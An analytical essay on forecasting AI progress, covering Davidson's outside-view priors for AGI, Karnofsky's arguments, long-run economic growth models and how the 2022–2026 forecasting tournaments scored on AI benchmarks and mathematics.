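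He also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. The price of computing fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and he expected it to fall by another factor of 100 by 2036. He averages four versions of this approach and gets 15%. Two of them start counting only when a training run uses as much computing as a human brain does in two weeks. Training runs had reached that level only recently, so these two versions exclude nearly all the years of failure.

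This table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| Combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

For the combined central estimate, he starts with 30% on each definition and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts these weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. He describes the weights as intuitive.

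Some of the inputs were soon out of date. For computing power, his cautious assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

### Whether a "first trial" means anything

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's method with diagrams. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong called the model worthless, arguing that the earliest attempts at any specific invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. On this view there is no clear-cut first trial, and the chance of success on a first trial can't be used to estimate the chance on later ones.

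Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments. Each test was something like a lottery ticket, so Edison could have found a good filament early or late. The critic replied that Edison's tests came at the end of a much longer process. Ancient Greek inventors could have worked for centuries without making an electric light, and the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before Edison's.

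The critic is right that the chance of success cannot have been the same in 1957 as in 2020. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic, and he tested how much it matters. In one variant, AGI requires several independent achievements, so its chance is tiny at first and rises for decades. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same as before. The estimate for 2036 then rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements, and to 6.9% with 100. (These variants assume no knowledge of how many achievements remain.)

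The light bulb example also doesn't show that the estimates are too high. If AGI was impossible until computers became powerful enough, the early failures are weak evidence about its chances now. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate from 8.9% to 12% for a first-trial probability of 1/100, and from 4.2% to 4.8% for 1/300.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies a 50% chance of success within 299 years, and people can discuss that claim without imagining a decisive experiment in 1956. The remaining objection is that nobody has good evidence for choosing 300 years over 100 or 1,000. A forecaster who ignores the details of AI would also fail to notice when the prerequisites were in place.

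### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's estimates to answer people who find such forecasts too wild to take seriously. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to bring about a radically different future. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also gave a 15 to 30% chance that it would make ours the most important century in history, for example by leading to a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

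He suggests that "too wild" usually means that a claim is very unlikely on some simple way of looking at it. For example, almost no startups become the next Google, so someone who says theirs will starts from a low prior and has to explain what makes their startup different.

The equivalent argument for AI is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important one. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky says this argument is close to what used to be his own biggest hesitation.

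His main reply is that our century isn't a random one. If civilisation has billions of years ahead of it, we live very near its beginning, when events could shape everything that follows. If people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that it happens in any one of them is about 1 in 1,000. He reckons this is still about 100 times lower than his own estimate, so he accepts that he needs further evidence.

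Some of that evidence comes from how unusual the present is. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and the attempt to build AI is less than a century old. Davidson's estimates, which use no information about AI's achievements, are lower than Karnofsky's, but not enormously. Karnofsky concludes that specific evidence about AI doesn't have to be overwhelming.

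The move from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 is the most important step, and it seems sound, because giving every century an equal chance is reasonable only for someone who doesn't know which century they are in. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 17%, near the bottom of his range, still requires evidence that is about 200 times more likely if ours is the most important century than if it isn't.

Karnofsky also distrusts any reasoning that would lead people who do live in the most important century to conclude that they don't. This objection is less convincing, because everyone who buys a lottery ticket, including the eventual winner, is right to expect to lose. The winner changes their mind when the numbers come out. A low prior is dangerous only if its holder would ignore evidence like the winning numbers.

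Karnofsky acknowledges that several of the reports he relies on came from his own organisation. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* examined whether his forecasts follow from those reports and found them reasonable, but suggested that he could also have used other sources.

### The record of AI hype

Another reason for doubt is that experts have supposedly been predicting human-level AI "within twenty years" ever since the field began. In the best-known example, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

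Karnofsky draws on an Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts, which found less of a repeating pattern of optimism about human-level AI. This optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, although later accounts often exaggerate it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier predictions had failed. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but mostly about "expert systems", programs that companies hoped to sell for narrow tasks.

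The record seems to contain one main period of excessive forecasts about human-level AI, rather than a failure every decade. One period is too few to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong. It does show that leading researchers can be badly overconfident about their own field, which is a reason to check the arguments behind their forecasts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the early optimism at the time, and the review's author guessed, without being sure, that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive.

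### The prior in late 2026

Davidson's and Karnofsky's estimates are from 2021, and Davidson's method gives lower probabilities as years pass without AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. In the simplest version of his method, each calendar year is a trial and the first-trial probability is 1/300. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, 71 trials will have failed and ten will remain, so the chance of AGI by 2036 will be 10/380, or 2.6%.

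Forecasters who study AI have moved in the opposite direction. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

These numbers differ so much because Davidson's method leaves out everything AI systems can do. In 2020, he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. He also warned that the method isn't useful when the evidence it excludes is reliable and informative. For example, it would be a poor way to predict the release of the next iPhone if the company had already announced the date. As of late 2026, people have a great deal of direct evidence about AI's progress, so 2.6% is not a sensible forecast for 2036.

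The prior can still show how strong the other evidence must be, and even a very low prior can rise quickly. Suppose that AI as capable as today's is 100 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Bayes' rule then raises the probability from 2.6% to 73%. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, but it would be surprising to see such capable systems if AGI were centuries away.

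However, if the same evidence were equally likely for every arrival date up to 2036, it would raise the chance of AGI in 2027 to only about 7%. To justify 35% or more for 2027, a forecaster needs evidence that favors 2027 over 2032, such as a measured rate of progress and a reason to expect it to continue. This evidence is the part of the case for very short timelines that deserves the closest examination.

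The formula is also a useful check on the argument that decades of failure are a reason to dismiss AGI. Suppose someone gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving by 2036 on that ground alone. With one virtual success and calendar years as trials, they would need a first-trial probability of about 1 in 10,000, which means assuming in 1956 that AGI would probably take about 10,000 years. The 71 years of failure can't be their reason for that assumption, because it describes what to expect before any of those failures happened.

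## World economic growth: which trend counts as normal

Another common reason to doubt that AI will soon transform the world is that the economy doesn't change that fast. World output has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable perspective, and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI before 2036. But a forecast that the economy will carry on as normal has to specify what will stay the same, because output changes even when its growth rate is steady, and the growth rate has also changed over the long run.

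### Three things that could stay the same

In 2019 the world produced goods and services worth $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, about twice as much as in 2000. These figures come from Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for Open Philanthropy of world output since 10,000 BC. Someone forecasting from 2019 could have held any of three quantities fixed:

| What stays fixed | Growth in 2037 | Output in 2037 | Output in 2047 |
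|---|---|---|---|
| The level of output | 0% | $74 trillion | $74 trillion |
| The growth rate | 3.7% | $142 trillion | $204 trillion |
| How much growth speeds up with each doubling of output | 20% | $500 trillion | Infinite |

The last row extends a curve that Roodman fitted to the whole record. On that curve, every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5.

The middle row is what most people mean by normal. It is a no-change forecast for the growth rate but a trend forecast for output, so a forecaster can't choose between the rows with a rule such as "assume no change until someone proves otherwise".

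For most of history, the first row would have given people good forecasts for a lifetime. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives annual growth of about 0.03% in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, rates at which output doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. If growth after 1820 had stayed at the rate of 1400, output in 2019 would have been about $1.3 trillion, less than a fiftieth of the actual figure.

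The middle row can't hold forever either. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that another 8,200 years of 2% growth would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not leave it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Some readers replied that creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more material, and he answers them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Even if he is right, his calculation has little bearing on this century. A thousand years of 2% growth would multiply the economy by about 400 million, which is far short of one economy per atom. Growth has to slow down or stop eventually, but the arithmetic doesn't settle whether it will speed up first, as Karnofsky thinks it may.

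### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into modes, periods in which output doubled at a steady pace. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fitted three of them to estimates of world output over two million years:

| Mode | Time to double output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
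| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

He combines the output x of an old mode with the output y of a new one as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The change is more sudden when a is larger. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which developed alongside farming and took over much more gradually.

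The world economy grew roughly 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and roughly 150 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson also compares growth under hunting with the growth of animal brains before humans, which gives a factor of about 150. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the economy will double every one to two weeks.

How likely a new growth mode seems this century also depends on whether we count years or doublings of the economy. Two new modes have appeared in two million years, or one per 10,000 centuries, which makes another one this century look very unlikely. But the economy doubled only about nine times under hunting and eight under farming before the next mode took over, and it had already doubled more than nine times under industry when Hanson wrote, so by that count the next mode is due. Doublings seem the better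 unit if new modes become possible only when an economy is large enough, as Hanson suggests, though nobody has established that.

He tested his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. A simpler version with four modes then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The version in the table, which he prefers, predicted 22-fold growth. He designed both versions knowing how output had grown in the twentieth century, so this is a weaker test than a real forecast.

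One forecast has since done badly. It had industry taking over in 2020, so the doubling time should have been falling from about 15 years towards 6.3, which is growth of nearly 12% a year. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took about 19 years. The timing of the next mode is also very uncertain. If the current mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier one did, the next begins in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode is used, and two of those dates had passed before the paper was revised. The forecast of doubling times measured in weeks is based on two economic transitions and some fossil skulls, so it should have a very wide range.

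### Roodman's curve

Roodman's model has no separate modes. Its core is an equation in which the growth rate g depends on output y:

g = s × y^B

Here s is a constant. Growth is steady if B is zero, while a larger economy grows faster if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. On his curve, the first doubling after 2019 takes about nine years, the second about six and the third about four. At that ratio, infinitely many doublings fit into 28 years, so the curve reaches infinity in 2047.

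Growth might depend on the size of the economy because ideas can be shared. Two factories can't use the same machine at once, but every factory can use the same design. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else, meaning workers, machines and skills. Output is the product of the two, so it is also 1. Each generation reinvests enough to raise each input by the amount of output. After one generation, both inputs are 2 and output is 4, a fourfold increase. After the next, both inputs are 6 and output is 36, a ninefold increase. If technology had stayed at 1, output would only have doubled each generation.

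To represent events such as plagues and wars, Roodman added random shocks to the model and simulated 10,000 futures from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the probability that it never did was 1 in 10^69. That last figure allows for random events and imprecise parameter estimates, but not for the chance that the equation is wrong. That chance is so much larger that the calculated figure is useless as a probability, as with the safety reports on the Large Hadron Collider.

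Several results suggest that the equation is wrong. When Roodman fitted the model to data before 1820 and simulated forward, actual output in 1820 came out at the 95th percentile. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even with the later data included, and the four values since 1990 were surprisingly low. The curve requires growth of about 9% in 2026, but world growth in recent years has been closer to 3%. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, nevertheless keeps the median of 2047. He presents the model as an outside view for challenging the conventional forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% or less.

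The data on early history are another weakness. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced widely used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the acceleration around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend, and thinks a one-off jump fits the data at least as well.

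In a comment on Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, as an earlier economist had estimated, while any value above zero still leads to infinity. But he agreed that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, and he gave significant weight to all of them being over. This is a large concession, because if the episodes are over, we can use the long record to explain how growth reached 3% but not to predict where it goes next.

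### What a date for infinity can mean

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth had already peaked in 1968, eight years after they published. Hanson fitted a curve of this type to world output, and it reached infinity in 2004.

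Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. If growth keeps depending on the economy's size in the same way, something outside the equation has to take over before the date when the equation gives infinite output, but the equation can't be used to predict what. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output in his model shot upwards and then collapsed.

The infinity in Roodman's curve also comes partly from its assumption that the world turns output into new ideas, and ideas into output, without delay. In his example with whole generations, output goes 1, 4, 36, 1,764 and so on, but always stays finite. Ord (2026) similarly argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the ability of AI systems that design their successors can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to build each successor shrinks towards zero.

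He also shows that growth can accelerate forever without the quantity becoming infinite on any date. Suppose each doubling of a quantity adds a fixed amount to its growth rate instead of multiplying it. The quantity eventually outgrows anything growing at a steady rate, but it is always finite. Over a limited range, such a curve can look much like Roodman's, so a good fit to past data does little to show whether growth would ever become infinite. The date Roodman's model gives is more useful as a rough limit on how long the model can hold.

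### How AI could restore the feedback

Growth did not keep accelerating through the twentieth century, although it should have if ideas make a larger economy grow faster. Davidson's explanation is that people changed how they used their wealth. For most of history, more output meant more food, so more children survived, and some of them had new ideas. From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier. More output no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

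If AI systems could do any job a person does at lower cost, a company could use its profits to build more of them, and they would produce both goods and ideas. Higher output would again lead to more workers, and their number would grow faster than it ever did through births.

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. He puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%, multiplying a chance of more than 30% that people develop sufficiently advanced AI in time by a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows if they do. Without such AI, he mostly expects growth to slow, because population growth is slowing and ideas seem to be getting harder to find. He therefore does not forecast that the familiar 2% will continue, with or without such AI.

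In a survey of economists that Davidson cites, the average forecast for growth in output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, and every economist thought it at least 90% likely that growth would stay below 5%. Davidson notes that the survey gave them growth rates only for the twentieth century and had no question about explosive growth. The economists rated their own expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10.

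### Objections to explosive growth

Growth of 30% a year would be far faster than anything observed. Even China averaged only 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018. Davidson replies that an objection based on lack of precedent would also have ruled out the growth rates of 1400 and 1900, each about ten times higher than the rates long before. His reply shows that the objection doesn't prove 30% growth impossible, but not that a third tenfold increase is likely. The evidence for the first increase also depends on data that Garfinkel distrusts.

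The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that the explosive results are a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. Growth settles down if returns to investment are slightly below a critical value, but output goes to infinity if they are slightly above it. But models of steady growth have the same problem. Davidson found that they usually need some parameter to have exactly the right value, and the explanations he found for steady growth were weaker than he had expected.

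For research by AI, Ord gives λ > β as the condition for progress to accelerate without limit. Doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ were 0.6, progress would accelerate without limit with β at 0.5 and slow down with β at 0.7. Nobody has measured either number for an economy run by AI, so we can't tell from theory alone whether its progress would accelerate or slow down.

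Regulation, mining, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust could also hold growth back. Davidson thinks it less than 50% likely that any such bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, partly because only one country would need to remove them. But it would take a while for one country to raise world growth that far. If an economy with 15% of world output grew at 30% and the rest grew at 3%, world growth would be about 7% at first and 20% after ten years, so other governments would have time to respond.

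### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most developed version of the bottleneck argument. It treats production as a chain of tasks in which plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If there are 100 equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution (how easily one task can replace another) is a plausible one half, then making the output of 50 tasks unlimited while the rest stay as they were only doubles total output. Doing the same for 90 tasks raises it tenfold, and for 99 tasks, a hundredfold.

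So most of the gain comes at the end. The example also shows that a bottleneck can still allow a lot of growth, since a hundredfold increase over 20 years is 26% a year.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the later growth in their productivity would not have happened. The steady growth rate that looks like the status quo therefore depended largely on businesses continually shifting tasks from people to machines.

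In their simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. They warn that these numbers may change, and the numbers have already changed once. Earlier that month, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted their paper as putting output 4% higher by 2040 and a detectable explosion some time after 2100. They also built their record of past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

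Other recent models point to much faster change. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that fully automating software research, plus 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. Trammell and Korinek review the literature and conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how soon, which growth theory can't determine.

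### The evidence by late 2026

AI has not visibly changed the long-run trend. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, still describes American growth as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, though he thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed it up. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes his point that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. A forecaster in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become might well have predicted a surge in growth that did not happen.

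Growth near 2% counts heavily against Roodman's curve. It is only weak evidence about which of Jones and Tonetti's two simulated futures to expect, because growth stays modest in both until machines have taken over most of the weak links. In 2021 Davidson saw no sign of explosive growth in the data and took this as a reason to doubt that it would happen within about 20 years, but not to doubt that it would happen later.

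*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns published forecasts into very different growth scenarios. In one of the lowest, AI raises annual growth by about 0.12 percentage points for ten years, and the economy ends that period about 24% larger. In the highest, annual growth rises from 2% to 15% in 2027 and to 30% from 2028, which makes the economy 12 times larger after ten years. Data for 2027 will severely test the highest scenario.

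The paper also includes a forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will cause human extinction. He expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Because he predicts ordinary growth until then, ordinary growth figures are no evidence against his forecast.

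## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress, 2022 to 2026

We have to wait decades to learn which forecasters were right about growth, but only a year or two to check some forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts of this kind that we can now score.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022,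 a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The institute was mainly interested in disasters by 2100. On average, the experts put the chance of human extinction by then at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, its research director, Ezra Karger, says in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Karger warns that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of such unlikely events. But if the most accurate forecasters of the near future had mostly taken one side, that would have been some reason to trust that side.

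By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
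| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but even they thought each of these outcomes less likely than not.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes for superforecasters and 600,000 for experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

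### Why "no change" still scored well

Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This seems odd given the large surprises about AI. The institute attributes it to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, which kept to their trends.

A forecaster can get a good overall score while failing on the few questions that mattered most. Suppose 38 questions each ask whether something will change, and only four of the changes happen. One forecaster gives every change a 3% chance, and another gives every change 20%. The first is badly wrong about all four, yet gets a slightly better average Brier score, 0.100 against 0.103. The logarithmic score reverses the order, with an average penalty of 0.40 for the first forecaster and 0.37 for the second.

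Superforecasters and experts also had nearly identical accuracy overall. In the examples above, superforecasters consistently expected less change than experts, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. This tendency helps in fields where little happens, so it is neither a general skill nor a general fault.

Short-run accuracy also had no clear correlation with views on long-run risk. This is less surprising given that the accuracy score combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone with excellent judgement about AI could have ended up anywhere in the ranking. A person can also be right about olympiad medals but wrong about extinction, which depends on what capable systems would do and how people would respond, as well as on how capable the systems become. The tournament so far gives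 almost no reason to prefer either estimate, 1% or 6%, over the other.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

### What a surprise proves

The superforecasters had given the olympiad result a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, so their penalties under the logarithmic score were 3.77 and 2.45. The experts' probability was about 3.7 times as high, and the difference between the penalties is the natural logarithm of that ratio. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the odds that the experts have the better view by the same ratio, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should now put that chance at about 79%.

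That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that superforecasters are badly calibrated. Events with a true chance of 2.3% happen about one time in 43, and anyone looking through 38 questions will notice the one with the worst forecast.

Together, the four AI results look much more damning. Their ratios multiply to about 65, which would raise the probability from 79% to more than 98%. However, multiplying them assumes that the results were independent, but the same advances in language models contributed to all four.

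Suppose the superforecasters thought there was a 10% chance that AI progress would be fast, and that each of the four results had a 90% chance if it was fast and a 1% chance if it was slow. Each result would then have a 9.9% chance overall, close to the superforecasters' real average. If the results were independent, all four would happen about one time in 10,000. In this example they all happen 6.6% of the time, because fast progress makes all four likely. The penalty for the whole set is 2.7, hardly more than the 2.3 for a single result.

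If the experts made the same assumptions but gave fast progress a 25% chance, the probability of all four results together would be 16%, only 2.5 times the superforecasters' figure. So the four surprises are little better than one as a test of which group to trust.

The four results are much stronger evidence about AI itself. Under these assumptions, both groups should be almost certain after seeing them that progress is fast, and should revise every other forecast that depends on the speed of progress. A superforecaster who dismisses each result as a one-in-ten accident would overlook how strong the evidence is when the results are taken together.

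### The forecasts of 2025

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys its members every month. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists and economists, and 60 superforecasters. LEAP also surveys members of the public.

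Its first report misstated one result, giving a 23% chance that AI would be in a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the best match. A forecaster could answer 23% because they were sure that 23% of the panel would choose it, or because they saw a 23% chance that everyone would and a 77% chance that no one would. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording after criticism.

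In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI models would complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the work. METR's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts could still turn out right, but only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

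By then the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

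Other people had done better in 2025. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress by December, and 421 people replied. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were hardly typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
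|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

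Where there are two figures, the second includes OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared around the time of the survey. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath and too high for SWE-bench, so forecasters do not always underestimate AI benchmark scores. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than the rest, which fits the tournament's finding that short-run accuracy is a poor guide to who is right about the long run.

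The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, has since compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many people thought extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts.

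Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had correctly forecast a higher score for December 2025 than the panel forecast for December 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

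Todd was grading himself, and some of the predictions he graded weren't formal forecasts. The 18 months also cover a single burst of progress, which would make anyone who had expected one look right. But his conclusion doesn't depend much on his grading, because the misses on FrontierMath and revenue are so large.

### Mathematics in 2026

The biggest miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven open problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. A survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this rank. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. The median in the 2023 edition was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so the expected date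 moved back by about four years during a year of rapid progress.

According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. The company said it had fully solved 63% of these and special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it failed on most of them. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

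Other forecasters had also been wrong, though by less than the surveyed researchers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. On a Metaculus question that opened in October 2024, the median forecast from 17 people was December 2035.

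Some of that gap comes from the wording of the questions, so forecasts of "AI solving a Millennium problem" may be about different events. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years. Alpöge's proof would count as substantial help from AI under LEAP's question but might never count under Metaculus'.

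As with the two hospital forecasts, we can't judge how bad the forecast of 2054 was from the median alone. A researcher with that median who thought the chance was the same every year would have given about a 5% chance by the end of 2026. The penalty under the logarithmic score would be 3.1, and the researcher would have been surprised. A researcher with the same median who was 90% sure of a date between 2039 and 2069, with probabilities that follow a bell curve, would have given it about one chance in 700, for a penalty of 6.6. That researcher's model of mathematical research was almost certainly wrong.

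People who give wide ranges are better protected against this, but few seem to. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. Carlini could therefore show in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, two years before the answer was due, that people were overconfident.

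Todd says his estimate was low partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. This was reasonable, and many mathematicians would have agreed, but it was a guess about something nobody had observed.

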